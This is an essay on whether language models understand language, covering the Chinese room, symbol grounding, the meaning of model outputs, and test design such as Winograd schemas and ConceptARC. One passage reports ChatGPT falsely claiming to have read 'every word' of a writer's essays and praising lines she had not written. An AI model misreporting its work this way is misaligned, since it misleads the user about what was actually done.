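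Block also suggested that the machine might be physically possible, since its tapes might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber answers that current physics limits the information a region can hold, however finely matter divides. Block also proposed restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. That reduces the number of 20-word strings from 10⁸⁰ to about 4 × 10⁵⁸, but two such messages in a row can take more than 10¹¹⁷ forms. Block conceded that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

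His most practical suggestion was a hybrid that combined fairly few stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He pointed out that it would not have to be perfect, since people in a long test get bored, misread sentences and reply by free association. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rules out this version by insisting that the table be exhaustive and not rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". This is reasonable in an argument about what a table alone could do. But as a rival explanation of a real system's output, the hybrid is more worrying than the full table because it could exist.

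### What a smaller system must have found

A terabyte holds 8 × 10¹² bits, so a program of that size cannot store even one bit for each of 10⁸⁰ inputs. If it answers well across that range, it must use regularities among the inputs to treat many of them alike, much as EQUATION covers every falling time with one formula while LOOK-UP needs an entry for each. Defenders of machine understanding also argue that the most efficient way to predict text about the world is to represent the world, so a system that has compressed so much text has probably learned something about what the text describes.

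Compactness shows that a system has found some structure, but that structure may belong to the text rather than its subject matter. The step from compactness to understanding therefore needs an argument. ELIZA's one-line rule for sentences containing "you" and "me", for example, covers an unlimited number of inputs but relies only on a regularity in English wording.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, state a subtler version of this objection on a sceptic's behalf. Any system that predicts text efficiently will need internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. An internal state that responds specifically to the Golden Gate Bridge might be such a variable, without being *about* the bridge in the way a person's concept is. They think the state must meet further conditions, including helping to produce the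 system's successful answers.

Suppose a program has to learn from short stories such as "Ana put the key in the drawer and drove to the garage", each followed by a question about where something is. It could follow the rule of answering with the last place mentioned, or the rule of keeping a record of where each object is and updating it whenever someone moves one. The last-place rule uses only the wording, and it gives the wrong answer, "the garage", when asked where the key is. The record is a conceptual representation because it stands for the positions of things however the story describes them. Both rules are tiny compared with a table of all possible stories.

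If the last-place rule is right for 90% of the stories, a program trained on 1,000 of them can use the rule and memorise the 100 exceptions. With a million stories there are 100,000 exceptions, but the procedure for keeping a record stays the same length. The compression argument therefore gets stronger as the range of text grows relative to the system's storage. It is weak when a surface rule leaves few exceptions or when the system has room to store them.

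There are also surface rules between these two. A program could answer with the last place mentioned in a clause that contains the word "key", which would correctly give the drawer. But if Ana puts the key in her bag and takes the bag to the office, this rule will never place the key in the office. Someone could add a rule for bags, then others for cars and for people who change their minds. A set of rules that succeeded for every story, however worded, would have to work out an object's location from its container's location and update it after each move. Such rules would be hard to tell apart from a record of where things are, so the distinction between the structure of text and the structure of its subject matter becomes harder to maintain over an open-ended range of stories. Real tests cover only part of that range, and a surface rule can still do just as well on that part.

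Block also proposed a rival that needs no vast table. A computer could work out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It would solve the same equations repeatedly, so its storage would not grow with the conversation. Block thought such a machine would arguably not be intelligent, because it would be computing the paths of particles and not doing philosophy. But the simulation would presumably contain a counterpart of every representation in your brain. The example raises doubts about whether a simulated thinker thinks, but it does little to show that a system can give good answers without representing the subject.

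### Why the inference works for people

Oral examinations work because a candidate can't memorise an answer to every question an examiner might ask. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words and forgets the wording of nearly all of them. If that person answers ten unexpected questions well, memory alone is a poor explanation.

Suppose a language model is trained on ten trillion words, about 45,000 times as many as the person has encountered. Its training text probably includes textbooks, past papers and forum discussions of the same questions. A student without understanding might have a 0.5 chance of answering each question correctly, while a shallow method with access to all that text might have a 0.9 chance. The same ten correct answers would then give a ratio of about 600 for the student and 1.7 for the model. The same standard applies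 to both, but the answers are weaker evidence of understanding in the model because a shallow method is more likely to have produced them.

Training on most written text is still very different from having Block's table. Ten trillion words contain at most about ten trillion different 20-word strings, a negligible fraction of 10⁸⁰, so most long sentences that a user writes will be new to the model. But people have asked and answered common questions in many different wordings, so a shallow method may only need to find similar text and adjust it.

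That would make a model resemble Block's hybrid, with remembered answers for the usual questions and general patterns for the rest. Beckmann and Queloz cite research suggesting that language models can memorise passages word for word and learn the statistics of short word sequences. They do not think this is all that models do, but these abilities mean that McDermott's "set of tricks" is no longer entirely imaginary.

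Examiners also rely on the fact that, in people, abilities connected with understanding tend to go together. A student who can explain a method can usually apply it and spot mistakes in it, so an examiner who tests one of these abilities learns something about the others. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a case in which these abilities did not go together. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines must rhyme. When asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme.

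The researchers who reported this case called it "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great. The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann find that too dismissive. The model had enough information about rhyme to explain the scheme and recognise its own error, even though that information didn't control what it wrote. Either way, the explanation was poor evidence that the model could write the poem. A few well-chosen questions can be good evidence that a person understands a whole subject, but testers have to check separately whether a language model can explain something, do it and correct its mistakes.

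Good output from a language model can still be evidence of understanding if it includes answers to questions on which extensive reading would not help a shallow method much. A question that is hard for a person may be unsuitable if its answer is in thousands of documents. A trivial question about an arrangement of household objects that nobody has described before may be better.

### Whether only the output matters

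Many people who use language models would say they don't need to know whether a model understands, as long as it gives them what they want. Rapaport comes close to this view. He thinks Turing was right that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. But he also warns that taking a model's output at face value raises social and moral problems, whether or not the model has passed a Turing test.

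Queloz and Beckmann call people who care only about output "indifferentists", and note that more people act on this view than defend it in print. Their reply, the *reintroduction argument*, is that indifferentists will have to ask about understanding anyway as soon as they need to decide whether to trust a new answer.

Their main example is a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient and receives an unexpected diagnosis. She might find that the model scores 95% on a set of medical test cases. But a model that relies on superficial cues could have the same score as one that tracks how diseases cause symptoms, and the two may diagnose her patient differently. She might look instead at how the model has done on similar patients, but the relevant similarities depend on what is causing the illness, which is what she is trying to find out.

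The doctor needs something that carries over from the old cases to the new one, and according to Queloz and Beckmann, this has to be the process that produces the answers. She may ask whether the diagnosis would change if the medically important facts were different, whether it would stay the same if irrelevant facts changed, and whether it fits the model's output about the disease's course and treatment. Philosophers have proposed each of these properties as a mark of understanding, so the doctor is trying to tell whether the model understands, even if she never uses that word.

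The same reply applies to someone who insists that a language model only matches patterns. They still have to separate patterns that reflect how the disease works from patterns that merely reflect how people write about it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who draws this distinction, and trusts one kind more, has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

An indifferentist could answer that doctors already trust many things on their record alone. Once a laboratory has validated a blood test on thousands of patients, a doctor can rely on it without asking whether it understands anything. This works when the new patient is like a random member of the group the laboratory studied. But the doctor in the example consulted the model because her patient was unusual, so the reintroduction argument is much stronger for rare cases than for routine ones.

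The doctor could also answer some of her questions without looking inside the model, for example by changing a detail in the patient's history and checking whether the diagnosis changes as it should. So even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that understanding consists in having the right internal process. Someone who holds an ability-based account could accept that the doctor needs to know whether the model understands, and say that she is finding out what it can do. Queloz and Beckmann would reply that a few altered cases leave her with the same problem, since she still has to judge whether the next case is like them.

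The need for trust also depends on how easily someone can check the answer itself. A programmer can run code against a good set of tests, whatever process produced it. A doctor may be able to order a scan that confirms or excludes the diagnosis. But a person who uses a program to translate a letter from a language she can't read has no such check.

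## Whether text alone can give a system meaning

Some philosophers would not accept even a perfect record of answers as proof that a computer understands language. They argue that a computer handles symbols by their form alone, so the symbols mean nothing to it, however sensible its replies look. If they are right, harder test questions won't settle the matter, because a test can only show that the replies are good.

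### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle published the best-known version of this argument in 1980. He imagined himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules to match the characters by shape and passes out other characters, which are correct answers. The people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand the questions or his answers.

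The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The first premise states a view Searle called *strong AI*. He included himself among the things that could run the program because he thought a computer, simply as a computer, has nothing that he lacks in the room. The second premise rests on the thought experiment. In 1984 he added a general explanation: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content.

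Searle aimed this argument at programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which used scripts to answer questions about restaurant stories. Their method was not shallow. In 1978 Schank said that by "understand" he meant his program could create "a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" representing the events of a story. Searle did not dispute that the program built such a chain, but he said its understanding was zero rather than partial.

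Whether a system understands a text is therefore a separate question from how deeply it represents the text. Searle objects that a program's internal record stands for a hamburger only to the people who interpret it. Finding such records inside a language model would rule out the claim that the model uses only a shallow method, but it would not answer Searle's objection. Schank had moved closer to Searle's view by 2015, when he said that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

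### The systems reply

The most common answer to Searle, known as the *systems reply*, is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system does. On this view, the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rule book, the stored characters and the notes he makes as he works.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and could converse in Chinese outdoors, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

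The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block replied that this would be more like having two people in one head. If someone asks in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer will come from the program and its data, not from what Searle ate. Because his memories and opinions don't affect the answers, his failure to understand Chinese does not show that nothing there understands it. This weakens the second premise as an argument against strong AI, but it doesn't establish that anything in the room understands Chinese.

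Many readers feel sure that nothing in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese, but that intuition may be unreliable because the room would work so slowly. The man in the room could in principle run a language model with pencil and paper. A small model with a billion adjustable values needs roughly two billion additions and multiplications for each token, so at one a second, without sleep, he would take about 63 years to produce one token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle's reasoning to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Slowness may likewise hide a system's understanding from us, though, as Tim Maudlin pointed out, it does not prevent the system from understanding.

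David Chalmers used a parody to attack the premise that programs are purely formal. In the parody, recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Unlike a printed program, a running one is a physical process with causes and effects. This leaves open which causes and effects would make one of its states about something, such as hamburgers.

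### Connecting symbols to the world

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen and eaten one. For this reason, proponents of the *robot reply* concede that a computer shut in a room cannot understand Chinese, but propose giving it cameras, wheels and arms so that it can learn as a child does. Searle answered by adding a ticker tape to the room, printed with digits from a video camera. The man doesn't know where the digits come from and follows the rule book to process them. He has more symbols to work with but still doesn't know what any of them mean.

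Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man reading a tape is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and a hamburger. Another kind of link might work, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew what it was. Brains raise the same difficulty, since the eye also turns light into signals for the brain, and nothing in a single neuron identifies their source. Searle thought the brain's biology can produce understanding but did not explain how.

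In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work some of it out, as codebreakers do, by using what they know about languages and the world. But a person with no first language would keep looking up characters forever without learning what any of them mean.

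Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to an ability to recognise things. A system that can pick out horses and stripes by sight can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and can then recognise the first zebra it meets. Only some of the vocabulary needs a direct connection to perception, and text can supply much of the rest. A model trained only on text lacks that initial connection. Many current models also process images, which gives them some connection between words and how things look, although Searle would say that the images are just more uninterpreted symbols.

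### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models. In their story, two English speakers are stuck on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place.

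The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for comments, it can get away with general praise because she reads a relevant meaning into it. But when a bear attacks, she asks for help making a weapon from a few sticks. Here "the conversation fails fatally", as the blogger anotherpanacea writes in *Denotation Without Answerability*, because the octopus has nothing useful to send.

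Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment has only the expressions. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), they concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning.

The story combines two claims. The first is that a request for help with a bear would expose the octopus, but that depends on what has passed through the cable. If the islanders had sent each other a whole library, including advice from park rangers, the octopus could have found a suitable reply. A chatbot trained on that kind of text can give advice about bears, so asking for such advice is no longer a good test. The second claim is that the octopus would not know what a bear is even if it sent excellent advice. Better output does not answer this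 claim, because the claim is about what meaning is.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied that a word's meaning can lie in the role its concept plays among other concepts, a view philosophers call *conceptual role semantics*. On this view, an internal state might represent kiwis because it is connected to the states for "bird" and "flightless". A model could learn such connections from text. In anotherpanacea's illustrations, the model could recommend a smaller coconut, or ask the bear's colour before advising the islander whether to climb a tree.

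The view is most convincing for logical words. A person who means "and" by a word will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer each of them from "A and B". Nobody learns these inferences by observing an object that "and" refers to, so lack of contact with the world is no obstacle to meaning "and" by a word.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) answer that an electronic AND gate has the same pattern. It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the 1 could represent a high voltage or a bright light. The pattern amounts to the word "and" only if what it connects can be true or false, and they deny that a model's outputs can be. That denial is part of the dispute, but they are right that one pattern can fit several subjects. The same branching diagram might describe a family's descendants or a company's chain of command.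 A diagram with hundreds of thousands of connected labels would fit far fewer subjects naturally, so the objection is weaker against a whole vocabulary than against one word. Even then, Searle would say that a good fit shows an observer how to interpret the network but gives the network no meaning of its own.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen rely on *semantic externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, rather than looking for meaning inside the model. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her claim about Peano is false. Her word still refers to Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong,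 because she got the name from people who used it for him.

A language model also gets the name from such people. Its training text consists of what Mandelkern and Linzen call "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", and they argue that these histories are enough for the model's words to refer to things. By the same reasoning, the octopus could refer to bears without being able to recognise one.

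If this is right, the symbol grounding problem does not prevent a model's words from referring to things. But reference is then also easy to achieve. Lucy refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so showing that a model's words refer would be weak evidence that the model understands them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that a person who hears a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed it. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since most people could not say that they have it. They know of no clear argument either way about whether a model can have one.

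### The dispute over meaningful output

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the outputs of language models are literally meaningless. They argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs, and that language models have neither.

They support the first premise with an example. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helps to determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners have a more sensible interpretation.

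They base the second premise on how the models work. The software breaks text into tokens that often do not match words, and the model has no information about whether the tokens encode English or a sequence of amino acids. Training rewards it only for predicting tokens. When a chatbot outputs that a bat is a mammal that can fly, they say, there is no fact about which kind of bat it means. They argue that readers supply a meaning, as with an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like a sentence. They call this "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can learn true things by relying on it.

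Stone and Stojnić (2026) reject the first premise in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, mainly with examples of people. In one, someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The sentence is false, and would lose a point in a quiz, because "rats" still means rats. In another, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient, it would be odd to say the message had no meaning.

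On Stone and Stojnić's account, a word gets its meaning from the conventions of a language. Which word someone has produced depends on how it was selected and on the word's history. Earlier uses of words shape how a language model selects them, but not how wind or waves leave marks that look like words. Stone and Stojnić compare the model's output to a chess computer's moves, which count as chess although the computer does not intend to follow the rules.

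Pronouns are harder, since "she" can refer to different people on different occasions, and many philosophers think the speaker's intention determines which. Stone and Stojnić cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Readers tend to take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make better sense. Sentence structure seems to override the speaker's obvious intention here, but this shows only that structure sometimes determines the reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" has several possible readings, and structure alone does not obviously settle which is correct.

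The examples of slips show that a speaker can say something meaningful without the particular intention that matches the words, but not that a producer with no intentions at all could do so. The person who said "rats" still intended to speak English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could insist that meaningful speech requires at least that intention.

Their case against models also has a weak point, the claim that "bat" has the same vector in every sense. This is true only when the software first looks up the token. Attention then adjusts the vector to the context, as Keller and Eisenmann describe, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models generally distinguish fine-grained senses of words. So in the reply about flying mammals, something inside the model may well determine which "bat" it is using.

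Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument that does not depend on single vectors. They imagine a language, English*, with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the training text in English* had the same statistics as ours, a model would learn the same weights from it and produce the same outputs. Training would therefore respond to patterns in the text, not to what the text means. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that the weights alone determine meaning. Externalists can accept this result, because they would expect identical models that learned from different communities to refer to different things.

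Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots need the outputs to be meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to be reading "every word" and praised lines that she had not written. Critics can call these claims false only if the claims are meaningful. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe hallucinations as outputs that are false on their most natural interpretation, and they can say the same of ChatGPT's claims, so this argument doesn't decide between the two positions.

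### Meaningful words, meaning something, and understanding

A chatbot's reply raises three separate questions, though people often treat them as one: whether the words mean something, whether the system means something by them, and whether it understands them. The answers can differ even in ordinary cases. A photocopy of a book contains meaningful sentences, but the copier means nothing by them and understands none of them. An actor who says "I have poisoned the king" understands the line without meaning it. Someone who says "rats" by a slip of the tongue understands the word but means cats.

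Stone and Stojnić answer yes to the first question and leave the second aside. They call meaning "a low bar" because, on their account, a sentence can be meaningful without a mind behind it. If they are right, a chatbot's meaningful sentences are not evidence that it understands them. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, likewise denies that a model understands meaning just because it produces text people find meaningful.

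Hattiangadi and Schoubye's position has more to do with understanding, because their second premise is partly a claim about what models have inside them. The beliefs they require can be implicit, and they describe these as internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with those of the things. Researchers can look for such units in a trained model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that models lack them, based on how models process tokens and what their training rewards. But as Keller and Eisenmann warn, a simple training objective does not show that a model has learned only simple things.

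### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Searle later stated his conclusion in terms of consciousness as well as understanding. He held that a thought, unlike a written sentence, is about something without anyone having to interpret it, and that such a thought must at least be capable of being conscious. *Understanding without Consciousness* quotes the physicist Roger Penrose, who appeals to ordinary usage, in which understanding "requires some 'awareness'". Harnad came to think that even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world would lack the feeling of understanding.

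This view is attractive for reasons beyond usage. Grasping a difficult sentence usually feels like something, and experience would explain how a symbol could mean something *to* a system and not only to the people who read its output. Connecting symbols to cameras, however extensively, does not obviously explain that.

On the other side, people judge understanding by what others say and do. We credit toddlers and dogs with understanding some words without first determining what they experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who correctly answers 12 when asked for the sum of 5 and 7, but whose conscious experience is of hearing and understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" It seems natural to say that this person understood the question. If so, the feeling of understanding does not determine whether someone understands.

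A related argument involves *zombies*, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experience. If understanding requires consciousness, as Searle holds, a zombie that discusses poetry for an hour understands none of it, and nobody could discover this from its behaviour. Something can be real but impossible to detect, so Searle's critics are too quick to conclude that an undetectable difference is no real difference. But the example shows that if we accept Searle's condition, we can't use behaviour to distinguish those who understand from those who don't.

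Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that their opponents confuse meaning with the experience of meaning. They point out that once Évariste Galois had introduced the mathematical idea of a group, groups had properties that no one had yet thought of. This shows that facts about groups do not depend on anyone's experience of them, but not that something without experience could understand those facts. They agree with Searle that his room does not understand Chinese, because its crude rule book contains no model of how meanings are related, but they think language models do understand.

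Whichever side is right, evidence of understanding is not by itself evidence of consciousness. If understanding does not require consciousness, a system could understand without being conscious. If it does, correct answers and accurate internal representations are evidence for only part of understanding, and the rest needs separate evidence that the system is conscious.

A chatbot's own statements are not evidence of whether it understands. In 2024, ChatGPT said yes when asked whether it understood English words. When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, ChatGPT agreed and added that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense". People have written both kinds of sentence many times, so a model trained on their text could produce either one whether or not it experiences anything.

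## Test items that shallow methods should fail

A *diagnostic item* is a question that a shallow method should get wrong and a system that understands should get right. Translation provides many of these, because the target language can require a choice that the original leaves to the reader. Wilks's favourite was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." The English does not mark whether "several" refers to the soldiers or the women, but a Spanish translation must use *varios* for the soldiers or *varias* for the women. Readers assume that the women fell, because people who are shot at tend to fall.

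In 1994 Wilks wrote that he could not imagine how any serious statistical method would get this right, which was part of his case that such methods had a ceiling. The only shortcut he considered was a rule that pronouns are usually male, which would wrongly choose the soldiers.

Other shortcuts do better. With only two possible answers, a coin toss is right half the time. Taking "several" to refer to the nearest earlier noun gives the women every time, without any information about guns. Wilks had also used the sentence in print since 1975, so it may already be in the training data of a system trained on a large collection of text.

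A second sentence, made up to break the nearest-noun rule, is "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several miss." Here "several" refers to the soldiers. Any rule that ignores the last word will give the same answer for both sentences and get one wrong.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis contained a pair of this kind. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators. Hector Levesque, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposed in 2011 that such pairs could replace the Turing test, and in 2012 he published a fuller version of the idea with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern.

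*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the design rules. A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, each with a pronoun that could refer to either of two noun phrases. Changing the word has to change which noun phrase the pronoun naturally refers to. The meanings of single words must not give the answer away, which excludes "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. Words that often occur together must not give it away either, which excludes "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Both sentences have to read so naturally that people hardly notice the ambiguity.

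The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", where "small" can replace "large". Answering it requires knowing what fits inside what, as Bar-Hillel's box and pen example does. Testers show a system one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing scores 50% on average. People score about 95%.

The only Winograd schema competition was held in 2016. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58% in the preliminary round, which used 60 pronoun problems from published texts. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), a system first beat chance on the schemas themselves in 2018, with 57.1%. In May 2019 Kocijan and others reached 72.5% with a language model, and in November another team reached 90.1%.

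A language model can answer these questions without any component built for them. Software replaces the pronoun with each noun phrase in turn and compares the probabilities the model gives the two versions. If "because the trophy is too large" is more probable than "because the suitcase is too large", the software chooses the trophy. Some teams also trained their models further on thousands of similar problems.

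Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge, were among those who declined to conclude that the models had common sense. One reason was that some items contained cues to the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Roofs are often "repaired" and trees seldom are, so a model can work out what "it" refers to by word association alone. Other researchers found 37 such items in the standard set of 273.

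The cues that people identified cannot account for a 90% score. A program that got all 37 items with those cues right and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57%, close to the best result of 2018. To reach 90%, it would also have to get about 89% of the others right. Subtler cues could help with those.

Leaked items are harder to assess. The schemas were on the web for years, and articles about artificial intelligence have cited the trophy sentence hundreds of times, so a model may have seen some of the test in training. Kocijan and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Yanai Elazar and others, who blamed lenient scoring, remaining cues and leakage for much of the apparent progress. When Elazar's team corrected for these, scores fell significantly. The team tested models given extra training on labelled examples, so the results do not apply directly to models without that training.

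The broadest reason is that the test is narrow. Its sentences are short, cover few subjects and all pose the same kind of question. A system might use the fact that large things do not fit into small ones to interpret a pronoun, but not to plan how to pack a suitcase. The test's creators had assumed that any system would need common sense to interpret the pronouns, because people seem to use it, but they came to regard this as a mistake.

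In February 2011, years before any system did well on the challenge, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that it would produce clever techniques for solving it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". His early warning weakens any accusation of moving the goalposts. Others proposed early on that systems should have to explain their answers, but the organisers did not require this because they had no clear way to grade explanations. Later studies found that models that answered correctly often could not pick the correct explanation from a list, though those studies predate today's models.

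Given this history, a high Winograd score is poor evidence that a model has common sense. The history does not show that the models lacked common sense, because a test with flawed items is poor evidence either way.

### Changing the details of a problem

Testers can guard against leaked answers by changing a problem's details and keeping its structure. If Ana has 14 marbles and gives Ben five, a new version might have Tom give away eight of his 23 stamps. Someone who subtracts can solve both, but a system that has only stored the first answer can't solve the second. Testers can also change the structure and keep most of the wording. If Ben gives Ana five marbles instead, the answer rises from nine to 19.

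The largest recent test of the first kind uses coloured grids instead of stories. In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that each show a few grids before and after a transformation. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler puzzles of this type, grouped by ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

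For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator that can produce any number of examples of the same rule. They used it to create 1,600 new tasks, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23%.

Neither of two simple explanations fits these figures. If the model either found a task's rule and applied it perfectly or failed completely, it would solve all ten grids on about 63% of tasks and none on the rest. If its successes were scattered at random over all the grids, it would solve at least one grid on nearly every task and all ten on about 1%. The results lie between these patterns. The model seems to do much better on some tasks than on others, but it is seldom fully reliable on any.

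It may have found the right rule more often than it answered correctly, because an answer counted as correct only if every cell matched. A solver who knew the rule but had a 10% chance of a slip in each grid would get all ten grids right only about 35% of the time. To separate slips from misunderstandings, someone would have to check whether the wrong grids were near misses or correct applications of a different rule.

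The same study gives a rough idea of how much public test items can inflate a model's score. The reasoning models averaged 54% accuracy on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new tasks. Leakage may explain part of the gap, but the new tasks may also be harder. The counting tasks, for example, display the result in a less familiar form.

An 18-million-parameter network that processes only grids did better than all of the much larger language models after training on 24 examples of each rule. It got 77% of the test grids right and solved all ten on 58% of the tasks. A high score can therefore come from practice on the same rules that are in the test. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so they found unreliability in some 2026 models, but their results do not cover the strongest commercial ones.

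In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the correct answer to a classic test of whether a child can keep track of another person's beliefs. In the original, a character finds a closed bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". A child who passes realises that the character will expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, often passed the original test but gave the same answer to the altered version, where it was wrong.

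The model seems to be repeating a familiar story, but Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study in which many of the errors disappeared when the text spelled out what a transparent bag implies. The model may have been able to represent beliefs but failed to infer that a person can see into such a bag. However, the hint also makes the problem easier for a shallow method, because a sentence about seeing the popcorn comes closer to stating the correct answer.

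GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence about current systems. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write that models which solve advanced mathematics can still fail on altered trick questions, such as variants of the question of whether a kilogram of metal weighs more than a kilogram of feathers. They cite a 2023 study, so it is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 make the same mistakes.

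A lower score on an altered problem does not by itself show shallow processing, because irrelevant details affect people too. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and they find it easier to check a rule about under-age drinkers than a rule of the same logical form about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner report that language models show similar effects. Altered problems are therefore most useful when people also attempt both versions. In one line of work on analogies between strings of letters, variations that did not affect people's scores lowered those of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

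### Defining a concept and using it

A student who can define a haiku probably understands what one is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why that inference works for people and whether it works for machines.

They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that classifies every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. Examiners can therefore choose a small set of questions, which the researchers call a *keystone*, such that

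if a human *f* agrees with *f*\* on every keystone question, then *f* = *f*\*.

The guarantee covers only human interpretations. A machine that can misunderstand in ways humans don't might pass the keystone questions and still have the wrong interpretation. The researchers call this *Potemkin understanding*, and the failed ABAB rhyme is one of their examples.

Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. Each model was then tested on three ways of using the concepts it had defined correctly.

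| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the top row because the researchers doubled the error rate on yes-or-no questions, so that guessing would score 1. The 0.55 therefore does not mean that models misclassified more than half the examples.

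In another test, models produced an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether their own example fit it. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 but the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03, so such inconsistency was already rare in some models in early 2025.

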